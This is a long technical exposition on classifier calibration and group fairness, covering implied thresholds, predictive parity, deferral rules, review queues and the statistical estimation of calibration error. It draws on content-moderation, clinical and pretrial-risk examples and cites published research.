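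Both errors in this example harm the patient, so the ratio can be based on the patient's interests. In moderation, a wrongful removal mainly harms the person who wrote the post, while missed bullying harms someone else. The ratio then depends on whose interests the platform puts first, which data cannot settle. Bakalar and colleagues want people to make this choice openly, before anyone examines the model.

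### One threshold can apply two standards

The formula 1/(1 + c) gives a threshold for the probability that a case is positive, but a decision system can apply a threshold only to the score. The *implied threshold* is the actual probability of a positive outcome among cases whose score equals the decision threshold. If the classifier is conditionally calibrated, the implied threshold equals the decision threshold in every group, but otherwise a single decision threshold can correspond to different implied thresholds across groups.

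Take again the classifier that is calibrated for group A and inflated for group B, and suppose that the platform removes posts from 0.6 upwards. The implied threshold is then 60% for group A and 45% for group B. Turning the cost formula round gives the cost ratio that would justify each implied threshold:

c = (1 − implied threshold) / implied threshold.

This ratio is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, for group A and 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, for group B. The platform acts as if it would accept two wrongful removals to catch three bullying posts in group A, but nearly four to catch three in group B. The inflated scores give harmless posts by group B's members less protection, even though nobody chose this.

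Bakalar and colleagues make the same calculation for a doctor who treats women in the top two risk levels and men in the top three. The risk at the margin of treatment is one in four for women and one in six for men, so the implied cost ratios are 3 for women and 5 for men. The difference is reasonable if the doctor believes that a missed cancer is worse for men. Otherwise, something has gone wrong, such as a systematic overestimate of men's risk.

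Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, uses this equivalence to argue that miscalibration is unfair. Suppose that a score of 8 means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants, and that judges detain everyone who scores 8 or more. Long argues that the result is the same as if the scores were calibrated and judges openly detained Black defendants who scored 6 or more and white defendants who scored 8 or more. People would recognise the open policy as discrimination. The argument is strong because it needs only the premise that people who pose the same risk should face the same standard, and doesn't depend on base rates or on any particular theory of fairness.

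Such differences occur in practice. In data from Broward County, Florida, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than 50% of the time, and men with the same score more than 60% of the time. A judge who detained everyone with a score of 7 or higher would apply a stricter standard to women. In *Designing equitable algorithms*, a diabetes model that ignored race and ethnicity would have denied screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it, and screened about 9% of white patients who could expect to be worse off for it.

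Calibration in the population as a whole doesn't prevent this. Hoessly constructs an example with 50 men and 50 women who each score 0.8 or 0.2. Overall, 80% of those who score 0.8 have the disease and 20% of those who score 0.2 do. But among people who score 0.8, the rate is 40% for men and 90% for women, and among those who score 0.2, it is 10% for men and 60% for women. With a threshold of 50%, doctors would do better to treat none of the men than to follow the model, and better to treat all of the women. If the score were calibrated for each sex, neither could happen, because the average risk within each sex would be at least 50% for people above the threshold and less than 50% for people below it.

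If sufficiency holds, a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in every group, so the implied thresholds are equal. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, point out that a threshold can be consistent across groups without being the best one. Doctors can correct for this by finding the score at which the actual risk reaches the level they want.

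Conditional calibration is stricter than any single threshold requires. Hoessly gives another example, in which half the patients score 0.8 but have a 90% risk, and the other half score 0.2 but have a 10% risk. Every score is wrong, yet the model treats the right people at any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8. A team that knows its threshold can therefore concentrate on the cases near it, but a team that doesn't has to check the whole scale. *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) emphasises that some miscalibration is unavoidable in practice. The two groups' implied thresholds will therefore rarely be identical, so how far apart they are matters more than whether they differ.

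### Easy cases far from the threshold

Comparing implied thresholds means looking at people at the margin, for whom a slightly different rule would change the decision. Error rates average over everyone, including people whom any sensible rule would treat the same way. Economists and statisticians call this the problem of *inframarginality*. Corbett-Davies and Goel trace it to Ayres (2002) and Simoiu and colleagues (2017), who studied discrimination in human decisions.

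Bakalar and colleagues give the example of the post "Happy birthday!", which no moderation system would remove but which still counts in the denominator of the false positive rate. In the two-group example with a threshold of 0.5, the platform removes 90 of group A's 660 harmless posts, or 13.6%. If group A's members also wrote 1,468 birthday greetings, each with a score of zero, the platform would still remove the same 90 harmless posts, but the rate would fall to 90 out of 2,128, or 4.2%, the same as group B's. The scores would remain calibrated, because none of the greetings is bullying.

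Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a more troubling case. Suppose prosecutors start to enforce minor drug laws, mostly against Black people. The new defendants pose little risk of violence, so judges release them before trial. The number of Black defendants detained unnecessarily stays the same, but the total number who would not have offended rises, so their false positive rate falls. By that measure, a policy that harmed Black people would have made the system fairer to them.

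People can also exploit easy cases deliberately. Bakalar and colleagues imagine bad actors who learn that a platform equalises false negative rates and post large amounts of obvious harassment. In the two-group example, the platform could roughly equalise these rates by setting a threshold of 0.5 for group A and 0.2 for group B, so that it misses 38% of group A's bullying posts and 36% of group B's. If members of group B then post 270 blatant threats, all of which score 1 and are removed at once, group B has 466 bullying posts, and the platform misses only 70 of them, or 15%. To match group A's 38%, the platform would have to remove only the group B posts that score 0.9 or more. The threats would therefore make it more lenient towards group B's other bullying posts, and it would leave up 178 of them instead of 70.

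The positive predictive value has a similar weakness because it averages over all flagged cases, including the most obvious ones. In the calibrated example, it differs between the groups even though both face the same standard. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* (DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends comparing outcomes at the threshold instead of among everyone above it. Conditional calibration avoids the problem by comparing cases with the same score, so adding easy cases at one end of the scale does not affect the comparison at any other score.

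### When the same threshold is wrong

The case for a single threshold requires only that the ratio of the harm from a false positive to the harm from a false negative be the same in each group. If both kinds of error did twice as much harm in one group as in the other, the best threshold would still be the same for both.

Critics can reply that the ratio often differs between groups. Bakalar and colleagues accept this and change their example so that the cancer is more aggressive in women. If a missed cancer is six times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy for women and still four times as bad for men, the women's threshold falls to about 14%. The doctor should then treat the women whose risk is one in six, and would miss only 1 of the 9 women with cancer. The gap between the sexes' false negative rates widens from 21 percentage points to 32, although the new policy is better for women and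 no worse for men.

Long thinks pretrial detention is probably worse for Black defendants and their communities, which might justify a higher threshold for detaining them. In medicine, the method in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) allows each group its own treatment effect and threshold. On a social network, abuse from one group might lead to physical violence more often than abuse from another.

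A single threshold isn't always appropriate, as the critics say, but that is a reason to use different thresholds rather than miscalibrated scores. If c is 1 for group A and 2 for group B, the platform should remove group A's posts at 50% and group B's at 33%. It can do this directly if the scores are calibrated in each group. If they are not, it can't know which standard it is applying to either group. Miscalibrated scores could produce the right difference between the groups, but only by coincidence, as Long notes.

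The argument also assumes that the right decision depends only on the outcome the classifier predicts. Pfohl and colleagues studied models that doctors use to decide who should take statins, which estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. They assumed that statins reduce everyone's risk by the same proportion, so that people at higher risk benefit more. If the drug worked less well in one group, two patients with the same risk could need different treatment, even with perfectly calibrated scores. Two items with the same score could likewise need different treatment in Meta's review queue, where severity and speed of spread also count.

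Corbett-Davies and Goel list other complications. A cautious decision maker may want to treat uncertain cases differently, and the value of one decision may depend on others, as when a university wants a diverse class. A bank may also have more creditworthy applicants than money to lend. It then can't approve everyone who meets the cost-minimising threshold, and calibrated scores alone don't determine whether it should lend to the safest applicants or give some groups priority.

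## What changes once the decision system applies its own rule?

Conditional calibration doesn't make decisions equally reliable in every group, because a threshold of 0.5 treats a post that scores 0.6 like one that scores 0.9. In the calibrated two-group example, the removed posts break down as follows.

| Threshold and group | Posts removed | Share scoring 0.3 | Share scoring 0.6 | Share scoring 0.9 | Bullying among removed posts |
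|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, group A | 300 | – | 67% | 33% | 70% |
| 0.5, group B | 100 | – | 80% | 20% | 66% |
| 0.2, group A | 600 | 50% | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.2, group B | 300 | 67% | 27% | 7% | 42% |

The last column, the positive predictive value, is lower for group B because a larger share of its removed posts score just above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, bullying also makes up different shares of the posts left up: 130 of 700 in group A (18.6%) and 130 of 900 in group B (14.4%). The platform's first classifier had equal predictive values at a threshold of 0.4 only because, with the numbers chosen for it, half of the flagged posts in each group scored 0.4 and half scored 0.8.

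Better estimates don't remove the gap. Benger and Ligett point out that it appears even when each score is the person's true probability.

This matters for anyone who uses the success rate of decisions to look for discrimination. The economist Gary Becker proposed such an "outcome test" for lending, arguing that if minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender has probably demanded more of them. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give a case where the test fails. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Police officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. The outcome test would suggest bias against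 black drivers, although the officers apply the same standard to everyone.

### Can a different rule make the decisions equally reliable?

In *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) show that when scores are calibrated, the positive predictive value equals the average score of the flagged cases. This holds for any decision rule that uses only the score, the group and chance, including a threshold. To equalise positive predictive value across groups, a rule therefore has to flag cases with the same average score in each group.

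Sometimes no decision rule can make removals equally accurate in both groups. If every post in group A scored 0.34 and every post in group B scored 0.196, the scores would be conditionally calibrated, but any selection of posts would have an average score of 0.34 in group A and 0.196 in group B. Even when the same scores occur in both groups, the only single threshold certain to work is one that flags only the top score. On the invented platform, that means removing only posts that score 0.9. In both groups 90% of removals would be correct, but the platform would catch only 108 of the 536 bullying posts.

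Separate thresholds are more flexible, particularly if the platform can choose randomly among posts that score exactly at the threshold. Suppose it keeps the threshold at 0.5 for group A, and in group B removes all 20 posts that score 0.9 and a random half of the 80 that score 0.6. It then removes 60 of group B's posts, of which 42 are bullying, so the positive predictive value is 70% in both groups. But the platform now always removes a post that scores 0.6 if its writer is in group A, and only half the time if the writer is in group B.

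The group with the lower scores gets the higher threshold. This helps the group when the decision is a burden, such as removal or detention, and hurts it when the decision is a benefit, such as a loan. Canetti and colleagues find this troubling, because a bank that equalised predictive values would often demand more of the disadvantaged group. On the COMPAS data, the same approach produces a more permissive rule for white defendants than for black ones.

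*Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Baumann, Hannák and Heitz, 2022) derives the most profitable decision rules when positive predictive values must be equal across groups. In one simulation, a bank gains 7 from a repaid loan and loses 3 from a default. It serves a large group with a low repayment rate and a small group with a high one. Its most profitable policy under the constraint is to lend to everyone in the small group except the people most likely to repay. Excluding them lowers the repayment rate among the small group's borrowers to 56%, which the bank can match in the large group without turning away many profitable customers there. This is a good reason to check who gets selected whenever equal predictive value is a target for decisions.

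### An exact solution and its price

Benger and Ligett set a stricter goal: the share of positives must be the same in every group both among flagged cases (p) and among cases the system leaves alone (q). If the system flags a fraction m of a group, then

base rate = m × p + (1 − m) × q, so m = (base rate − q) / (p − q).

Once p and q are the same for everyone, a group's base rate determines how many of its members the system must flag.

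Their algorithm finds the pairs of p and q attainable in each group. For a given m, flagging the highest scores first, with a lottery at the last score if necessary, gives the largest possible p. Mixing in randomly chosen cases gives the smaller values. The algorithm then looks for pairs attainable in every group and chooses the one that minimizes the loss from errors.

On the invented platform, the most accurate solution keeps the threshold of 0.5 for group A, so p is 70% and q is 18.6%. The formula then requires the platform to remove 2% of group B's posts. It could give each post that scores 0.9 a one-in-three chance of being removed and each post that scores 0.6 a one-in-six chance. On average, that removes 20 posts, of which 14 (70%) are bullying, and leaves 182 bullying posts among the other 980 (18.6%), the same percentages as for group A.

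Total mistakes rise only from 384 to 408 out of 2,000. But all the extra mistakes involve group B, where the platform now catches 14 of 196 bullying posts instead of 66. The platform also leaves up posts that score 0.9 while removing others by the same group that score 0.6.

Benger and Ligett tested the algorithm on three sets of data. An ordinary threshold here means acting when the probability is at least 50%.

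| Data and groups | Accuracy with an ordinary threshold | Accuracy with the algorithm | Positive predictive values with an ordinary threshold | Common value with the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit scores, white / black | 88.2% | 86.8% | 91% / 79% | 91% |
| COMPAS scores, white / black | 66.3% | 65.6% | 66% / 68% | 64% |
| Incomes in California, men / women | 81.9% | 81.7% | 80% / 76% | about 78% |

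The COMPAS result is only an illustration, because it was calculated by giving each COMPAS rating the reoffending rate of both groups combined and assuming that this rate was right for each group.

Accuracy falls by less than 1.5 percentage points in every case, but lost accuracy is not the only harm. For the credit and COMPAS scores, no threshold can produce the required decisions for white people, so the rule must pass over some of them in favour of other white people with lower scores. Baumann and colleagues prove that the best rule of this kind passes over higher-scoring people in every group but one. A person refused a loan while someone less likely to repay gets one has a reasonable complaint, even if the figures for the two groups are equal.

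The algorithm assumes perfect calibration, but its guarantee weakens gradually when the scores are slightly wrong. Let ε be the largest difference between any score and the actual share of positives at that score, in either group. The algorithm calculates a group's positive predictive value as a weighted average of scores. The true value is the same weighted average of the actual shares, so the two differ by at most ε. One group's value could be too high by ε and the other's too low by ε, so the gap between the groups is at most 2ε. The same limit applies to the gap between groups among the cases left alone. If no score is off by more than 3 percentage points, neither gap can exceed 6 points.

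In practice the gaps were much smaller than this worst case. On held-out income data, the gap in positive predictive value averaged 0.5 points, compared with 3.6 under the ordinary threshold. It typically stayed below 1 point even when the researchers calibrated the scores with a tenth of the data. The number of groups is a more serious limitation, because each additional group rules out some pairs of p and q, and eventually there may be no pair that every group can attain.

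### Leaving some cases undecided

A system has more options if it can pass cases to someone else. Suppose the platform removes posts that score 0.9, leaves up those that score 0.1 and sends the rest to reviewers. In both groups, 90% of the posts it removes and 10% of the posts it leaves up are bullying. The reviewers receive 500 posts from group A and 280 from group B.

Canetti and colleagues prove that two thresholds per group can equalise both predictive values among the decided cases if the same scores occur in every group. Using data on 5,278 defendants, they came close to equality while deferring fewer than 20% of decisions. The thresholds were again much stricter for black defendants.

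They also describe a more powerful method, which defers cases until the remaining scores have the same distribution in each group. Any rule applied to both groups then produces the same predictive values and error rates in each for the cases it decides. On the invented platform, the system could decide 700 posts in each group: 400 that score 0.1, 200 that score 0.3, 80 that score 0.6 and 20 that score 0.9. It would defer the other 300 posts in each group to reviewers. The difference between the groups would then be in the deferred posts, where 58% of those from group A would be bullying, compared with 10% of those from group B.

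The system may also defer cases that aren't difficult. In this example, it defers 80 of group A's 100 posts that score 0.9. On the COMPAS data, the method deferred between a quarter and just over a third of all decisions, mostly about people with very high or very low scores. A deferral can itself do harm, since a defendant may stay in jail while waiting for another hearing. The method is therefore only as fair as the procedure that handles the deferred cases, and that procedure can't equalise every measure for the whole system when base rates differ.

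### Checking only the cases near the threshold

If equal predictive values are a poor target, a team that knows its threshold can instead check whether it applies the same standard to each group at that threshold. Bakalar and colleagues estimate each group's implied threshold with a measure they call the *prevalence at the threshold*.

When scores are continuous, almost no post scores exactly 0.8, so it is hard to measure what share of posts at that score are bullying. Lower scores are usually more common than higher ones, so the share among all posts that score between, say, 0.7 and 0.9 mostly reflects posts near the bottom of that range and comes out too low.

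The plain average can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose the scores are calibrated in both groups and each has 1,000 posts in the window. In group A, 500 posts score 0.72, 300 score 0.80 and 200 score 0.88. In group B, the numbers are 800, 150 and 50. The plain average is 77.6% for group A and 74% for group B, although the right answer is 80% for both. Predictive values have the same problem on a larger scale.

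Bakalar and colleagues instead fit a straight line to the outcomes in the window, separately for each group:

Y = β₀ + β₁(s − t) + error,

where s is the score and t is the threshold. At the threshold, s − t is zero, so β₀ is the estimated share of positives there. The slope, β₁, accounts for the fact that posts with lower scores are less likely to be bullying. Posts closer to the threshold also count for more. If the window extends a distance d on each side, a post's weight is

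[1 − (|s − t| / d)³]³.

With d = 0.1, a post at the threshold has a weight of 1, while a post that scores 0.72 or 0.88 has a weight of about 0.12. For the posts in this example, the line gives 80% in both groups.

The method works even if the scores aren't probabilities, because it compares the groups with each other rather than with the score. But it gives no information about the rest of the scale. In the version of the two-group example where group B's errors cancel out, 30% of posts scoring 0.3 in each group are bullying. A team that sends posts scoring 0.3 or higher to reviewers would find no difference at its threshold. If the platform later raises the threshold to 0.6, the implied threshold will be 60% for group A and 35% for group B. Checking every score beforehand would reveal this difference.

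### A fixed number of review places

When reviewers take the highest-scoring posts until they reach capacity, the threshold depends on the day's workload. Suppose the invented platform can review 500 of its 2,000 posts. It takes the 400 posts that score 0.6 or more and chooses the other 100 by lottery from the 500 that score 0.3. The reviewers get 360 posts from group A, of which 63% are bullying, and 140 from group B, of which 56% are. The cut-off is 0.3 for both groups. Among the selected posts, each group's average score still equals its share of bullying, so the scores remain calibrated.

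It matters that the platform fills the last places by lottery. If it instead gave them to the posts with the most views, and widely viewed posts were less likely to be bullying than others with the same score, the selected posts would contain less bullying than their scores imply.

Dividing the places in advance does more damage. If each group has its own team with 250 places, as might happen when the groups speak different languages, group A's team runs out of places partway through the posts that score 0.6, while group B's team gets down to posts that score 0.3. The cut-off is then twice as high for group A as for group B, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated. Together, the teams also find only 291 bullying posts instead of 306. *Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta used to divide its capacity in a similar way, by type of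 violation instead of by group, and later switched to a single ranking.

A system with several thresholds is simpler to assess. If the scores are calibrated, the average score between any two thresholds equals the share of positives there, and each threshold applies the same standard to every group. That share can still differ between groups. For example, among posts that score 0.3 or 0.6, 42% are bullying in group A and 39% in group B. A team that relies on the prevalence at the threshold has to repeat the check at each threshold.

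### Several models in one ranking

Combining calibrated models does not generally produce a calibrated score. Avadhanula and colleagues describe a system that ranks posts for review using many models, some of which detect only one type of violation. The system multiplies each model's score by a factor that depends on the model and the score's range. It estimates these factors from the severity that reviewers found in earlier posts and updates them every five minutes. It then uses the highest rescaled score as the post's predicted severity. In a test in August 2021, the method raised the value of the reviewed content, measured by severity and expected views, by 13% with the same number of reviewers. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.9% to 25.2%.

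The rescaling that Avadhanula and colleagues call "calibration" is not conditional calibration. It predicts severity instead of the probability of a violation, and its factors don't depend on the group.

Taking the highest of several calibrated scores can also produce a miscalibrated score. Suppose two models estimate the probability that a post is bullying. In group A, the first model gives all 100 posts a score of 0.5, while the second gives 0.2 to 50 of them and 0.8 to the other 50. If 10 of the posts scored 0.2 and 40 of those scored 0.8 are bullying, both models are calibrated. But the posts the second model scored 0.2 get a combined score of 0.5, though only 20% of them are bullying. In group B, both models give every post 0.5, and half of the posts are bullying. Each model is conditionally calibrated, yet a combined score of 0.5 corresponds to a 20% chance of bullying in group A and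 a 50% chance in group B.

The highest score can instead underestimate the risk when the models detect different violations. If a post has a 30% chance of being bullying and, independently, a 30% chance of being hate speech, the highest score is 0.3, but the chance that it breaks at least one rule is 51%.

Meta's system also deliberately overestimates the severity of posts flagged by models with few labels, so that reviewers check more of them and provide the labels needed to estimate how reliable those models are. This is a sensible way to respond to new kinds of abuse. Meta quickly built one such model after a wave of racist comments about black footballers, many of which relied on emojis. But if a new model mostly flags posts by one group, reviewers will temporarily see more of that group's posts than the best estimates of severity justify.

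The remedy is to test the combined ranking itself by checking whether posts at the same level turn out to be equally severe in each group. Bakalar and colleagues consider it necessary to start by checking individual models, but warn that these checks can miss problems that arise only when the models interact.

### People who overrule the score

Canetti and colleagues' proof assumes that, for a given score and group, the decision depends only on chance. A reviewer who reads the post breaks this condition, usually for good reason, because the text contains information that the score doesn't capture.

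Suppose the platform removes posts at 0.6 and reviewers then restore those they judge harmless. At that score, group A has 80 harmless posts and group B has 32. If the reviewers restore 60 of group A's and 8 of group B's, 86% of group A's remaining removals at this score are correct, compared with 67% of group B's. The scores are as well calibrated as before, so a test of the classifier can't detect the difference.

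Testing the people who make decisions is harder, because nobody records the probability at which they decide to act. In a constructed example by Simoiu and colleagues, officers search 71% of drivers in a red group and find contraband in 39% of those searches, while in a blue group they search 64% and find contraband in 44%. Both comparisons suggest bias against the red group. The figures would fit search thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would be harsher on the red group. They would also fit thresholds of 30% for red and 25% for blue, a bias against blue drivers, if guilty and innocent drivers were easier to tell apart in the blue group.

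Simoiu and colleagues therefore estimate the thresholds and the distribution of risk together. They applied the method to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that success rates alone could mislead in practice. To separate thresholds from risk, they had to assume that the risk in each group varies between police departments in a regular way. A platform is in a better position because it has a score for every post. If expert reviewers label a sample, the platform can take harmless posts with the same score and compare how often its ordinary reviewers restore them in each group.

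## How is it estimated from data, and how far can the estimate be trusted?

The examples so far assumed that someone knew how many posts at each score were bullying. A platform has to estimate this by labelling a sample of posts, and a sample shows gaps between scores and outcomes even when the classifier is perfectly calibrated.

### The procedure

1. Choose the groups before looking at any outcomes. Anyone who searches through enough groups afterwards will find one with a large gap by chance.
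2. Draw posts at random and have reviewers label them. If high scores are rare, draw extra posts with high scores.
3. Weight the sample back to the population. A post's weight is the number of posts in the population with its score and group, divided by the number in the sample.
4. Sort the scores into bins, which are ranges such as 0.5 to 0.6. Most classifiers give so many different scores that few posts share one.
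5. In each bin and group, subtract the weighted share of positives from the weighted average score.
6. Attach a confidence interval to each difference.

Suppose the platform can label 400 posts from group B of the two-group example. A random sample would include only about eight posts that score 0.9, so the 95% interval at that score would be about 21 percentage points either way. Drawing 100 posts at each of the four scores narrows that interval to 6 points either way. But the interval for the group's average gap widens from about 3.5 points to 4.6, because fewer labels go to the posts that score 0.1, which make up 70% of the group.

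The weights matter when someone combines results from different scores. When group B's scores are inflated, they exceed the share of posts that are bullying by a weighted average of 6.9 points. An unweighted average over the 100 posts from each score would give 10 points.

A team that already knows its threshold can label mostly posts near it and use the straight-line estimate described earlier.

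### What each measure detects

The difference in step 5 is the *signed gap*. It is positive when the scores are too high, a convention also used in *On the Richness of Calibration* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2023). Some researchers reverse the sign. In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020), a positive value means the model underestimates risk.

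The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces a group's gaps to one number. It ignores their signs and averages them, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the group's cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / cases in group) × |average score in bin − share of positives in bin|.

A *recalibration regression* fits a line instead. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log-odds of a positive outcome = intercept + slope × log-odds of the score.

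Calibrated scores give an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme, with high scores too high and low ones too low, while a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. Analysts can fix the slope at 1 and estimate only the intercept to find out whether scores are too high or too low overall.

The table shows these measures for four versions of group B, assuming the platform knows every outcome. In the last version, which appeared earlier, the shares of posts that are bullying at the four scores are 8%, 36%, 70% and 60%.

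| Version of group B | Average signed gap | ECE | Largest gap | Intercept, slope fixed at 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Inflated scores | 6.9 points | 6.9 points | 15 points | −0.65 | 1.0 |
| Cancelling errors | 0 | 5.6 points | 40 points | 0 | 0.5 |
| Errors that change direction twice | 0 | 4.0 points | 30 points | 0 | 1.1 |

The average signed gap and the intercept detect the inflated scores but miss the errors that cancel out, which the slope detects. None of the three detects the error in the last version. Its slope is 1.1, which chance alone could easily produce with 1,000 posts, but only 60% of the posts that score 0.9 are bullying. The regression is a useful summary, but it can't replace checking each bin.

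### Small groups look miscalibrated

Group B has 20 posts that score 0.9. If the score is right, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 20), or 6.7 points, so the 95% interval is about 13 points either way. If 18 of the 20 posts are bullying, that interval extends past 100%. The Wilson interval, which is designed for small samples, runs from 70% to 97%. To estimate the share to within 3 points either way, the platform would need about 380 labelled posts at a score of 0.9 and about 1,020 at 0.6.

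Chance errors don't cancel when the ECE averages over the bins, because it counts every gap as positive, whichever direction it goes. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this "folding". In their illustration, a model's true gap at one level of risk is 1 point, but the average absolute gap across samples is 2.5 points. Where the true gap is 4.5 points, folding adds only 0.2 points, because few samples have a gap in the wrong direction.

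When a bin is perfectly calibrated, the expected absolute gap is about 0.8 times the standard error (the exact factor is √(2/π)). For the calibrated version of group B, this gives the following.

| Score | Posts | Expected absolute gap | Contribution to the ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 700 | 0.9 points | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 2.6 points | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 4.4 points | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 5.4 points | 0.11 |
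| Total | 1,000 | | 1.6 points |

A perfectly calibrated group of 1,000 therefore shows an ECE of about 1.6 points. Standard errors are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a group of 100 with the same mix of scores shows about 5 points.

This can reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose an auditor has labels for 10,000 posts from group A and 100 from group B. If the scores for both groups are perfectly calibrated, the ECE will be about 0.6 points for A and 5 for B. If A's scores were instead all 3 points too high, B would still usually look worse. Minorities tend to have the smallest samples, so the measure exaggerates miscalibration for the people fairness audits are often meant to protect.

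### Corrections for chance

An auditor can first estimate how large the ECE would be by chance if the scores were calibrated. To do this, the auditor simulates outcomes in which each post is bullying with the probability given by its score, computes the ECE, and repeats this many times. If the real ECE is well within the range of the simulated ones, it is not evidence of miscalibration.

Other methods try to remove the bias. In *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023), Petersen, Ganz and colleagues square the gaps and subtract the amount that chance would add on average. They use as many bins as they can while keeping at least 10 cases in each and a share of positives that rises from one bin to the next. In their simulations, this measure was less biased than the ECE and the other measures they compared.

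Sadatsafavi and colleagues keep the absolute gaps but shrink them. Their most effective method shrinks every gap by the same factor, chosen so that the shrunken gaps, together with chance, would produce the average observed in the sample. If chance alone would produce at least that average, the corrected error is zero. When there was little bias to remove, the method could make the estimates slightly less accurate.

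Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, avoid the expected calibration error (ECE) because their groups differ in size. They instead compare the groups' average signed gaps between predictions and outcomes, and their recalibration intercepts. This removes most of the bias that comes from taking absolute values. Some remains because they report the absolute difference between groups, so random error in either direction still counts as a positive difference. Their measures can also miss errors that cancel within a group.

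No correction can make up for a sample that is too small. With 100 posts, the measured ECE would average about 7.7 points for group B's inflated scores and about 5 points for calibrated scores. The ECE from a single sample typically differs from its average by about 2 points, so an auditor often couldn't tell inflated scores from calibrated ones.

Petersen and colleagues predicted reoffending among 4,652 young people in Catalonia. They kept a fifth of the records for testing and examined 41 groups with at least 100 people each. Their estimates were so uncertain that they considered reliable statements about fairness nearly impossible. In a second study, of depression among more than 400,000 people, they required at least 2,000 people per group and could show that predictions were better calibrated for some groups than for others.

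They recommend reporting a separate interval for each group and leaving the comparison to experts. These intervals are informative, but readers may take an overlap to mean that the groups don't differ. At a score of 0.9, the interval is 6 points either way for group A's 100 posts and 13 for group B's 20, so the two overlap if the groups differ by less than 19 points. The interval for the difference is only about 14 points either way, so a difference of 16 points would be statistically significant despite the overlap. An audit that compares groups should also report the interval for the difference.

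### How bins and averages change the verdict

The inflated version of group B looks worse than the version with cancelling errors when measured by ECE, 6.9 points to 5.6. It looks better when measured by the largest gap, 15 points to 40, or by the root-mean-square gap, 7.6 points to 9.7.

Whether the ECE or the maximum gap is the better measure depends on what the platform wants to know. The ECE gives little weight to the 20 posts that score 0.9 because there are so few, but these are the posts the platform is most likely to remove. The maximum can reveal errors in their scores, but it is very sensitive to chance. Even for a perfectly calibrated group B of 1,000, the largest of the four gaps would average about 7 points. *KAISEN* (2026), which describes an auditing method for clinical risk models, reports both the average and the maximum, and these limitations are a good reason to do so.

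The choice of bins affects the estimate just as much. Suppose an auditor sorts the posts with cancelling errors into only two bins, below and above 0.7. The first bin now mixes posts whose scores are too low with posts whose scores are too high, so the ECE drops from 5.6 points to 1.6. Narrow bins avoid this mixing but contain fewer posts, so chance again distorts the estimate.

*KAISEN* also compares bins of equal width with bins that hold equal numbers of cases. Equal numbers keep any bin from being nearly empty, but they can distort the estimate when many cases have the same score. Suppose a program splits group B's 700 posts with a score of 0.1 into seven bins of 100, in file order. If the 70 bullying posts come first, the first bin is 70% bullying and the others contain none. The program then reports an average gap of 17 points, even though the score is exactly right for these posts.

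*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026), a study of programs that detect faked videos and images, had a milder form of this problem. When the researchers corrected how they handled tied scores, the measured error fell by a factor of two to four in every subgroup. The problem was worst in small subgroups, so it had also distorted comparisons between groups.

Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) avoid bins in *Measuring multi-calibration*. They sort a group's cases by score and, starting from the lowest, keep a running total of outcome minus score, divided by the number of cases. If the scores are calibrated, the total fluctuates around zero. A steady rise means the scores in that range are too low, and a steady fall means they are too high. The difference between the total's highest and lowest values is the *Kuiper statistic*, which equals the largest net error over any continuous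 range of scores.

Chance also affects this measure, but its expected size is easy to calculate. For a calibrated group B of 1,000, the expected size is at most 1.8 points. The inflated scores give 6.9 points. The cancelling errors give only 2.8, even though the gap at 0.6 alone is more than four standard errors. The total is small because few posts have high scores. A cumulative measure is a good overall test, but it can understate a severe error that affects few people.

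### LinkedIn's regression test

DiCiccio and colleagues developed a test for LinkedIn that also avoids bins. It checks for sufficiency, which they call predictive parity or predictive rate parity, so a classifier whose scores are equally inflated for everyone can pass.

The test estimates the share of positives in each group at a fixed set of scores. It uses kernel regression, a weighted average in which the records with the closest scores count most. It first averages over each person's records, so that someone with 1,000 records has no more influence than someone with one:

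estimated share at s = Σ (person's average of Y × K) / Σ (person's average of K),

where the sums run over the people in the group and K is a weight that shrinks as a record's score gets further from s. The test then compares the groups at each chosen score. It demands stronger evidence when there are more scores to compare, because each comparison is another chance of a false alarm.

The researchers used a simulation to show why repeated records matter. They generated 50,000 records for each of two groups, with slightly fewer positive outcomes in group 1 at the same score. They then added ten people to group 1, each with 1,000 records and unusually many positive outcomes, who together supplied a sixth of the group's records. When the researchers treated all records as independent, group 1 appeared to have more positive outcomes than group 2 at most scores. The test that counted each person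 equally recovered the original pattern.

A second simulation compared the kernel method, a 15-bin ECE and a newer binned measure as estimates of calibration error. All three were about equally accurate when each person had one record. The kernel method was much more accurate when some people had several records, but the simulated scores were better calibrated for people with more records, which favours a method that counts people equally.

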